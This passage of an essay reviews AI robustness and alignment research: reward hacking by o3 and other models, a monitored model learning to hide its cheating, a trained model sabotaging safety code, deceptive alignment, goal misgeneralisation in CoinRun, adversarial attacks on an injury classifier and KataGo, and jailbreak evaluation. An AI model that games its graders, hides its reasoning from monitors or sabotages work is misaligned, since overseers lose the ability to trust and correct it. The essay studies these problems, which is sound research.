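A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant suggests checking this by imagining that the AI fully maximised whatever it optimises for. A restriction that works only because the AI hasn't found a way around it fails the check. A design is robust to scaling down if a weaker version at least fails gracefully. For example, an AI might take only actions it predicts humans would approve of. This may be safe if its model of humans is accurate, but if the model is slightly wrong, the errors can build up until the AI is optimising for something more or less random.

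Robustness to relative scale concerns systems in which one part checks another. When one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems, improving only the first may lead it to produce plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Readers disagreed about which of these mattered. One cared less about scaling down, because engineers can test whether a component is good enough before relying on it. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) accepted the idea only four years later. Garrabrant acknowledged that people may have to build systems that aren't robust to scale and take care not to push them too far. His version of robustness has no agreed measure. Researchers can measure an image classifier's accuracy under attack, but they can judge only by argument how a design would behave at a level of ability that doesn't yet exist.

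*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in March 2023, describes relative scale in security terms. It considers how much access a main AI system has to the helper model that evaluates its work, from black-box to white-box. It adds that the "adversary" might be nothing more than "a relatively stupid optimization process", namely the standard method for training neural networks.

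### Pope's objection

About two weeks later, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope denied that training should be called an adversary. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023), he took security mindset to mean that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment research, and he saw no reason to believe this. He argued that most fields aren't like computer security, and that machine learning has so many strange results of its own that he distrusted intuitions from any other field.

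Pope's strongest argument is that partial success lasts longer in alignment than in security. When a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it and soon it blocks almost none. But Pope considers the alignment problem nearly solved if a training method produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time, because the mathematics of training won't change in response. As he put it, "There's no creative intelligence that's plotting your demise." He accepted that chatbots have adversaries, but wrote that these are the users and that ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself.

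He also didn't think good values require perfect robustness. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could probably make any human being behave badly, but we don't conclude that everybody is misaligned. Decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI could do the same. He asked readers to imagine a parenting manual based on security mindset, with proofs that the children would have exactly the goals their parents intended.

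Pope granted that a badly misaligned AI, once it existed, would be an adversary. But he argued that the possibility of one doesn't make today's research adversarial.

In the discussion that followed, Matthew Gray replied that the point of artificial intelligence is the intelligence, so the trouble could come from inside the system. He agreed that the training process isn't trying to trick anyone, but it does search through possible programs for one that scores well, and that program may be able to reason about its overseers. Gray thought most combinations of training data and scoring rule would produce an AI with the wrong goals, so designers need a security mindset when they choose them. Pope thought large models trained on human text already tend to infer what people mean from limited instructions.

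By then the two agreed on nearly everything except how hard it is to choose well. Soares had also wanted to avoid ever creating an adversary. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* likens the effort of designing an AI that doesn't become adversarial to that of designing a cipher, though the tasks differ. A comment on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* called it silly to build powerful adversarial optimisers in the first place. Neither side can settle the question with analogies, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on parables instead of evidence. The three critics have a stake in the answer too, because they run a company whose work, as they put it, their opponents say will destroy the world.

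### Models that exploit their graders

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave evidence of models cheating on their tasks. Companies were at the time training models heavily on tasks that a program could mark automatically. When asked to write faster code for a graphics chip, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a program that found the correct answer in the grader's memory, returned it, and disabled the timing check. METR found such cheating in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could see how the grader worked in many of the research tasks, which may explain the difference. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time.

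In 2016, Amodei and colleagues classed this kind of reward hacking as an accident, but it now looks much more like the work of an attacker who has read the source code. Nobody outside the system was attacking it, and we need not assume that o3 meant any harm, since training had probably rewarded similar shortcuts.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), an OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, bears more directly on Pope's 99% argument. The researchers found that a model in training had learned to make tests pass without doing the work, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. A second model that read the first model's written reasoning caught this easily, because the first model often stated its plan. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever the second flagged cheating. With enough training, the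 first model still cheated but no longer mentioned its plan.

Pope was right that nothing in the training process was plotting, but training favoured whatever cheating the monitor missed. The monitor therefore became much less useful, as a spam filter does when spammers adapt to it. When the researchers left the monitor out of the scoring, it kept working. A safeguard seems to face something like an attacker when training can improve a model's score by getting past it. Pope's argument holds up better for safeguards that training doesn't affect.

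*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) examines whether cheating could turn a model into a real adversary. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where they knew cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the tasks had never rewarded. When given safety research code to work on, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

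Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although it cheated as much as before. The result partly supports each side, because a flaw in the grading did lead to hostile behaviour, as Gray would have feared, but a small change to the instructions prevented most of it. Since the researchers had chosen tasks that allowed cheating and taught the model how to cheat, the experiment can't show how often this would happen otherwise.

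### Robust capability and robust goals

In all these cases the grader was at fault. A model can also learn the wrong goal when the grading is correct. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk, Garrabrant and colleagues, developed the vocabulary for this problem. It considered trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. Training selects such a model because it scores well, so the model may have any goal that leads to good scores on the training data.

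If the model's own goal agrees with the training objective on new data as well as old, they call the model robustly aligned. If the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, the model is pseudo-aligned. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose designers reward it for removing dust from a room. It might instead learn to value getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the robot encounters a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. This robot's designers rewarded the right thing, whereas the vacuum cleaner in the article by Russell and colleagues, which dumped its dirt and cleaned it up again, had been given the wrong requirement.

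The most worrying kind of pseudo-aligned model understands the training objective but pursues it only while doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and it is the only case in which a security researcher would recognise an opponent.

Vladimir Mikulik, who also co-wrote the paper, pointed out in a forum post called *2-D Robustness* that "robust" covered two separate properties. One is whether a model keeps its abilities in a new situation, and the other is whether it still pursues the intended goal.

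| | Keeps to the intended goal | Pursues another goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its abilities** | Works as intended | Achieves something nobody asked for |
| **Loses its abilities** | Attempts the right thing and fails | Attempts the wrong thing and fails |

Soares had explained why the top right corner is the dangerous one. A system with false beliefs about the world gets worse at what it is doing, which tends to limit the damage, and it has a reason to correct those beliefs. A system with the wrong goal may be as effective as ever, and it has no reason to correct the goal because it judges by that same goal.

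### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced such a failure on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The group included Laurent Orseau, who had worked on DeepMind's gridworlds. They used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The player starts at the left and has to get past pits and monsters to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns the only reward and ends the level.

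Researchers trained an agent to play a video game for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with a coin always at the far right. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still jumped the pits and dodged the monsters, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level and stayed there. In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had always earned the same reward, so the agent could not have learned from those levels which one the designers meant.

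When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much less likely to miss it. Pope could fairly say that a little more data solved the problem. But the researchers knew which two things to separate because they had set up the confusion themselves. The designers of a larger system would have to guess which of the countless coincidences in its training data mattered.

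The same paper reports an agent that learned to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was moved, the agent kept heading for that corner. One could object that none of these agents has a goal in any rich sense, and that "runs to the right" describes a habit. The researchers tried to answer this objection by calling behaviour goal-directed only if a goal explains it better than a fixed mechanism does. In a game this simple, the difference may not matter much, because the agent still needs skill to get past every obstacle and it used that skill for the wrong end.

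Language models can make similar mistakes. In another 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation, Shah, Varma and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher model worked examples that involved requesting the values of two unknown numbers before adding them. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?"

A security engineer would have trouble writing a threat model for CoinRun because there is no attacker whose knowledge and abilities it could describe. The researchers moved the coin, but a level designer who wasn't thinking about the agent could have done the same, and the new levels are legitimate inputs. It is also unclear which security property failed, because integrity means that a system works without unauthorised manipulation, and nobody manipulated this system.

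If the allowed inputs include levels with the coin in any position, the agent's worst-case error is 1, so the formula does capture the failure. But the error would also be 1 if the agent fell into a pit, and the two failures need different fixes. More training on the same levels should stop the falls, but it would also make the agent better at reaching the wrong place.

An engineer could name the agent itself as the attacker, as Shah and colleagues do in their 2025 agenda when they treat a model as an untrusted insider. That makes sense for a model that deceives its overseers, and restricting what a model can do limits the harm whether or not it is deceptive. But the CoinRun agent isn't deceiving anyone. A monitor looking for signs of hostility would see it run, jump and dodge monsters exactly as it did in training.

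## An injury classifier and a Go program tested for worst cases

Unlike the CoinRun researchers, most designers don't know in advance which failure to look for. Adversarial machine learning had a method for finding failures, which was to attack the model, repair whatever the attack exposed, and attack again. In 2022 alignment researchers reported trying this on two systems, a filter that removes injuries from stories and a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

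### A filter meant to miss nothing

Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation, built the filter. Paul Christiano had proposed the project, which followed his 2016 advice to use adversarial training and to measure progress by how hard it is to find a bad input.

Most work on aligning language models had aimed at good average performance, which is enough when no single mistake is a disaster. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, wanted a system that would never fail catastrophically while in use. Ordinary testing can't establish that. If a model causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 outputs, people who check 30,000 will probably find nothing wrong, but the model will fail about 2,000 times in 200 million outputs.

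The researchers needed a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe to practise on. Their system receives three sentences from a story and has to add a fourth in which no character is injured. One language model proposes sentences, and a second, the classifier, scores each for the likelihood of an injury. If the score is above a cut-off, the system discards the sentence and tries another. A catastrophe is an injury that the classifier lets through. Almost anyone can recognise an injury in a story, but nobody can define one with a formula. The attackers could write whatever they liked, whereas image researchers had usually limited theirs to tiny changes.

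The team first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 passages, mostly fan fiction, of which contractors had labelled about 10% injurious. Three rounds of attack followed:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 new training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the versions that still got past the classifier. After contractors had labelled them, there were 12,514 more examples.
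3. Contractors rewrote passages with a software tool, which produced another 4,904. The tool used the classifier's gradient to highlight the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up possible replacements, listed by how far each would lower the score.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the examples so far. In the final tests, they used a much stricter cut-off of about 0.2%. At that level the filter threw away about a quarter of harmless passages, but readers who compared filtered and unfiltered stories liked them almost equally well. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that much of the system's reliability came from this strict cut-off, and other tasks may not allow one.

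The researchers measured the result in two ways. First, they counted misses in 100,033 new passages that nobody had written as attacks. Of the 2,447 that contained an injury, the baseline and final classifiers each missed two, so three rounds of attack had made no measurable difference on this test. Second, they timed how long contractors took to find a passage that the classifier would miss.

| Average minutes to find a failure | Without the tool | With the tool |
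|---|---|---|
| Baseline classifier | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 44 | 26 |

This again measures the attacker's effort, which Lowd and Meek had counted in words and queries. Someone reading random passages would have to check about 50,000 to find one that the classifier missed, whereas a contractor with the tool could produce one in less than half an hour. The final classifier caught most of the passages that had beaten earlier versions, while passages that beat the final one usually beat the earlier ones too. The training had therefore removed some faults without adding many new ones.

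Doubling the effort needed to find a failure is a modest gain for a system that was never supposed to fail. Six more doublings would raise the time needed from 26 minutes to about 28 hours, and later doublings may well be harder to achieve than the first. Effort also matters less here than it did for spam, because a filter that must never fail can't rely on everyone giving up.

### Redwood's second thoughts

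Four months later the lead author, Daniel Ziegler, published a much harsher assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through, but he wrote that "we fell well short of that target." He also regretted the overly positive tone of their original announcement.

Some of the remaining failures were blatant. A colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier assigned it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict cut-off.

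Ziegler blamed the instructions for some of this. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so the contractors wrote borderline cases, such as a remark hinting that another character had slit someone's throat the day before. Training on these hints did not teach the classifier to catch descriptions of exploding eyes. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could repeat tricks that worked.

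Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. If so, the extra minutes show how long people took to find a passage in a different style, and are little evidence of how well the classifier recognises injuries in general. Several of the image defences had looked good in their designers' own tests for a similar reason. But Ziegler didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training can't work, because poor training choices could explain the results. The classifier was small and had learned little even from the attacks in its training data.

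Ziegler also came to think that the task was a poor model of the alignment problem. A classifier may miss an injury because it doesn't understand the passage. That is a failure of ability, and a bigger model would probably do better without teaching researchers much about alignment. The catastrophes that worried him take skill, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information. An AI with that skill only has to refrain from using it this way to avoid the catastrophe. He wanted future experiments to use catastrophes that an incompetent model couldn't cause. In Mikulik's terms, Redwood had tested whether a model keeps its abilities, although the team was more interested in whether it keeps to the intended goal.

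In the discussion under Ziegler's post, Quintin Pope tested GPT-3, a much larger model, on the sentence about exploding eyes. GPT-3 missed the injury when he asked directly but found it when he had the model go through the text step by step. One of the project's researchers replied that this was unsurprising, because the sentence came from an attack on a different model. A fair comparison would measure how long people took to fool GPT-3 with the same tools.

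### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo's failures are harder to blame on a lack of ability, because it is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

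In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is a contest, so KataGo had faced an opponent throughout its training. An attacker can also do nothing except place a stone or pass. In theory, idealised versions of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Their threat model falls between white-box and black-box access. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its parameters, and the network doesn't change in response to the attack. The team trained a second program, the adversary, from a randomly initialised network by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.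 It started against old, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, the team moved it on to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

Wang and colleagues were looking for an adversary that could beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but would lose to ordinary amateurs. A program that beat KataGo by playing better Go wouldn't have counted as an attack.

The researchers found two ways to beat the Go program KataGo. One adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

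So they trained another adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Go players now call this the cyclic attack. The adversary beat the unpatched KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human player. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour a move even on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

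Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but a person can copy its strategy without any computing. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as the team knew, no one had exploited either weakness, so three years of expert play had revealed very little about its worst case.

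### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

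Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, made a more systematic attempt to fix the problem. Go has no obvious perturbation set, so they had to define robustness themselves. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders no human would make and is hard to beat, measured by the computing power needed to train a successful adversary. More tentatively, they also wanted extra search to overcome any remaining weaknesses efficiently. Lowd and Meek had also measured the attacker's effort, but in words instead of computing power.

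They tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which had received much more training by then. The second ran for nine rounds. In each, the defender trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the defender. In the third, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design was the cause of the weakness.

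| Defended program | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's defence, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's defence, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's defence, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | The last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | A newcomer | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same newcomer | 4,096 | 4% |
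| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attacks were cyclic. The exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, apparently to take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and KataGo's network receives the illegal moves as part of its input.

The defences helped. By the end of the nine rounds, the defender almost always beat the adversaries it had trained against, and the new adversary nearly stopped winning once the defender searched more deeply. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study, reports that the cyclic adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But none of the defences stopped an adversary that had trained against it, while people who know about the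 ring have little trouble avoiding it.

Tseng and colleagues emphasise how little computing the attacks took. The newcomer needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the program it beat, and the last of the nine adversaries needed 26%. These percentages make the attacker's job look easier than it was, because the defender's total includes the computing used to learn Go. Within the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Defending against a fixed attack takes little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe.

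Wu gave a reason to doubt that this would be quick. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, he pointed out that there are combinatorially many possible cyclic positions, and that an adversary gains little by finding more once it has found one that works. The nine rounds therefore produced only nine of an enormous number of possible variations.

There seems to be no later public test of KataGo's defences as thorough as this one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still presents the original attack as a leading example of how to exploit a game-playing program. Researchers also still rely on KataGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to estimate who controls each part of the board. An appendix on "robustness" checks whether the results change when KataGo searches more or less. That check used games KataGo had played against itself, so it didn't cover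 play against opponents who set traps.

### Helpers that inherit the weakness

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave, who managed both Go projects, and his colleagues had already written that, as far as they knew, no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. If KataGo is exploitable despite its ability, more capable systems may be too.

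That would be a problem for most alignment plans, because they use a helper model to train or check the main one. As Hendrycks and colleagues had warned, training then favours any output that the helper overrates. Gleave and colleagues worry more about a weak helper than a weak main system. A main system with good aims could be safe even if somebody can fool it, but one that learned from a faulty helper may never have had good aims.

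They expected the danger to depend on how much the main system gains by fooling the helper. It is highest when the main system is trained to maximize the helper's score. This already happens with language models. Helpers trained to predict human approval sometimes give high scores to gibberish, so developers have to keep the main model from straying too far from ordinary text. The danger is lower when the main model only learns to imitate people, or when the helper inspects a finished model that was never rewarded for passing. But a company that has spent a fortune on a model is unlikely to scrap it after one failed inspection. It will probably adjust the training and inspect the model again, and each repetition raises the chance that training produces something the helper misses.

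The Go results only partly support this argument. KataGo was not updated while its adversary trained, whereas a helper can learn during training, with people correcting it when they notice the main model exploiting its errors. Gleave and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will always notice, or notice soon enough. OpenAI's experiment with a monitor, published two years later, supports their doubt, because the model learned to cheat without revealing it in the reasoning that the monitor read.

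They put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the world at 20% and the chance of solving it afterwards at 45%, which leaves a 35% chance that it is never solved. They called these figures subjective, and they counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They drew some hope from cryptography, where code-makers and code-breakers were evenly matched for decades before the makers pulled ahead. The Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001 was still believed secure when they wrote. They recommended that researchers meanwhile look for alignment methods that work even when the helper has weaknesses.

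### Whether capability brings robustness

The opposite view is that these weaknesses will disappear as AI improves, because a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for such simple tricks. Gleave and colleagues found this plausible, noting that pretraining on more varied data makes image classifiers harder to fool. Both Go studies also found that more search made KataGo harder to beat.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by giving each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, then checking whether models with higher scores also did better on robustness tests. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A correlation of 100% would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on capability and robustness, and −100% would mean that one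 order was exactly the reverse of the other.

| Test of robustness | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Small changes to photographs, found with the gradient | −41.8% |
| Language puzzles that people wrote to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Sentences altered to fool older models (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
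| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks found with the gradient | −28.4% |

More accurate image classifiers coped much better with difficult natural photographs, but they did no better against deliberate attacks and tended to do somewhat worse. The line between accident and attack is less clear in the language results. People wrote the ANLI puzzles to make models err, yet more capable models solve more of them. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI once measured something distinct but now mostly measures general ability. Later versions of KataGo likewise learned to beat the original cyclic attack but remained vulnerable to new ones.

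The negative correlations don't show that capability makes a model easier to attack. All 63 image classifiers had been through adversarial training, so the pattern may partly reflect how much ordinary accuracy each designer gave up for resistance to attack. Among the chat models, developers differed in how hard they trained their models to refuse, and a weak model may resist a complicated jailbreak because it can't follow the instructions. The sample is also old, and its strongest models, such as Llama 3 70B, are far behind those of 2026. Still, none of the correlations is clearly positive, as some should be if capability reliably made models more resistant to attack.

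Newer work suggests that deliberate training can help where capability alone doesn't. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending language model against each other, much as Tseng and colleagues had done in Go. The success rate of one automated jailbreaking method fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of an attack that uses the gradient fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, so a determined attacker still has a good chance of succeeding.

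*AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents, explains why such gains may not last. When a developer trains a detector on the attacks that beat it, the attacker can repeat the search against the new detector, so the attacker always moves last. Tseng and colleagues instead suggest a defence that keeps learning while the attacker is still practising. But Gleave and colleagues point out that opponents can influence the training data of a system that learns from them. They could poison it, as Nelson and colleagues did with SpamBayes.

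## Jailbreaks of chatbots and alignment measured by attack

A jailbreak gets a chatbot to answer a request it normally refuses, such as one for help making weapons. Security researchers see a jailbreak as a way to bypass a control, while alignment researchers see it as a case of a model doing what its developer trained it not to do. From 2023, both groups could run the same experiment and treat the result as evidence about their own problem.

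### Adversarial alignment

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) brought the two vocabularies together. It used "adversarial alignment" for the question of whether a model its developer has tuned to be helpful and harmless stays that way when a user chooses inputs to make it fail.

Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons for studying adversarial examples. The first is that real attackers exist, such as people who want to get malware past a detector. The second is to learn how a system behaves at its worst, even if nobody is expected to attack it. They were mostly interested in the second, so any input that made a model misbehave counted, whoever might send it. They noted that some alignment researchers see advanced AI as a threat to humanity's existence. If those researchers are right, an attack that makes such a model misaligned even once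 would be devastating.

Carlini and colleagues tested two automated attacks meant to make chatbots produce offensive phrases. The better attack succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2 and 61% against LLaMA, neither of which had safety training, and 8% against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned to avoid such language. The 8% could mean that the tuning worked or that the attack was weak. To find out which, they built test problems on GPT-2 that they knew had solutions, because they had already found one for each by brute force. The better attack solved only 11.1% of them.

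They then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, and altering the picture worked every time. They concluded that the failure of existing attacks did not prove that a text model would stay aligned, and conjectured that better attacks would succeed.

Later papers tied robustness and alignment even more closely together. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) call a model "more robust or more aligned" if it is harder to make it break its developer's rules, so by their definition an attacker can measure alignment by testing how hard that is.

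### What a jailbreak shows

A jailbreak can be seen as misuse, with the user as the adversary. On this view, the main question is whether the answer would really help someone do harm. A jailbroken chatbot does what its user intends but not what its developer intends, so it is unclear whether it counts as aligned under the usual definition, which mentions both.

The other reading is that the training is at fault. *Paradigms and Robustness* (Wei, 2024), a talk by an OpenAI researcher who had studied jailbreaks as a graduate student, describes two faults. The first is that a chatbot has learned to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these objectives conflict. The second is that the text that gives a model its abilities is far more varied than the examples that teach it to refuse, so the model may understand and answer a harmful request in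 a form that the safety training never covered. A stronger version of this reading is that training only taught the model which requests to refuse, and never gave it values opposed to harm.

A successful jailbreak fits both readings. One way to tell them apart is to test whether the model can recognise the harm. Wei suggests having a model draft an answer and then decide whether the draft is safe to send, which he says helps with most jailbreaks. If the model judges the draft unsafe, it could recognise the harm, but its training failed to make it use that ability when answering. If it judges the draft safe, it lacked the ability, like the Redwood classifier that failed to notice exploding eyes.

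It also matters whether the attacker needed a trick. A model that misbehaves only when someone deceives it may still have good values, much as Pope argued about people in extreme pain or hunger. But Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that testers can often get a harmful answer from leading models by sending an identical request many times. Nobody has deceived the model then, so the result supports the training explanation. A tester could also check whether a jailbroken model does harm that its user never asked for, which misuse wouldn't explain.

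Passing a jailbreak test is weaker evidence about a model's values than failing one. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well only while that serves some other goal, might refuse every jailbreak in the test to win its developer's trust.

### Attacks without limits

Image researchers let attackers make only small changes to an original picture, so that the right answer stayed the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on chatbots have no original input to stay close to. A chatbot should never give instructions for making a nerve agent, whatever the user types, so researchers almost always let the attacker type anything.

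The perturbation set is then all possible text, which is so large that the worst error is almost certainly 1 for every chatbot, so it can't be used to compare them. Researchers instead compare how hard the models are to break, but Beyer and colleagues say the field has no agreed definition of "hard". Most researchers run a collection of existing attacks and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce the outcome the attacker wanted.

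The lack of a limit also removes a useful check. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, recall that image researchers could test an evaluation by letting the attacker change the picture completely. Every defence should fail under those conditions, so if one didn't, the test was faulty. Automated attacks on chatbots often fail even with no limit, so researchers can't tell from a failed attack whether the model is strong or the attack is weak.

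### Who decides what is harmful

There is no formula for harm, so judging an answer requires reading it, and even people struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work. Early studies searched the answers for particular phrases. Most studies now use another language model as the judge.

Rando and colleagues list three problems with such judges. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. An attack may fool the judge as well as the chatbot. A defence may also resemble the judge. In the extreme case, a developer could build the judge into the chatbot and block every answer the judge labels unsafe, so the judge would rate the chatbot perfectly safe.

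Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers. The attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The gap varied by model, so changing the judge can change which of two models looks safer.

They also reworked a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests, estimating some of the numbers from a chart.

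| Judge | o1 answered safely | Claude answered safely | Chance of a gap this large if the models were equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.4% |
| Human | 92% | 90% | 38% |

o1 looks clearly safer under the automated judge, but the human judgments show no reliable difference. Beyer and colleagues add that the original paper's conclusions still hold because larger internal tests also support them.

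The number of attempts can matter even more than the judge. Some studies test one carefully prepared prompt for each harmful request, while others keep trying until something works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one chatbot gives a harmful answer 2% of the time and its judge is always right. Another chatbot never gives a harmful answer, but its judge wrongly labels 1% of its answers harmful.

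| Attempts per request | Score of the chatbot that fails 2% of the time | Score of the chatbot that never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

After 1,000 attempts, the score can't distinguish a chatbot that sometimes fails from one that never does. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the two kinds of study separately and to check apparent successes by hand.

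Smaller choices also affect the measured success rate. When Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on the same model with several reasonable technical settings, it succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time. Many test sets are also small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 58%. Companies also update their chatbots without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system. If one paper reports a success rate of 60% and another reports 40%, readers may therefore be unable to tell which model is safer.

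### Smaller problems

Schwinn and colleagues think part of the problem is that jailbreak tests measure alignment and robustness at once. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but not every developer trained its model to avoid that. A model without that training may reproduce the text even when nobody is attacking it. Its low score reflects which rules its developer chose and doesn't show much about how well the model follows them.

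They recommend studying simpler problems on models that anyone can download. A researcher could train a model to keep a secret key unless it receives a particular input, then measure how well attacks extract the key. Nobody would have to judge whether an output was harmful, and the researcher would know in advance that a successful attack exists, as Carlini and colleagues did with their test problems on GPT-2.

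This would bring back much of what made image research easy to measure, along with its main weakness. Schwinn and colleagues concede that simple tests could create a false sense of security, and that by simply rewording prompts, people have found jailbreaks that automated attacks missed. Rando and colleagues deal with this conflict by distinguishing papers that warn of a real danger, which can use a vague definition of harm, from papers that aim at scientific understanding, which should study a problem that can be defined. They want authors to state which kind they are writing.

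### More time to reason

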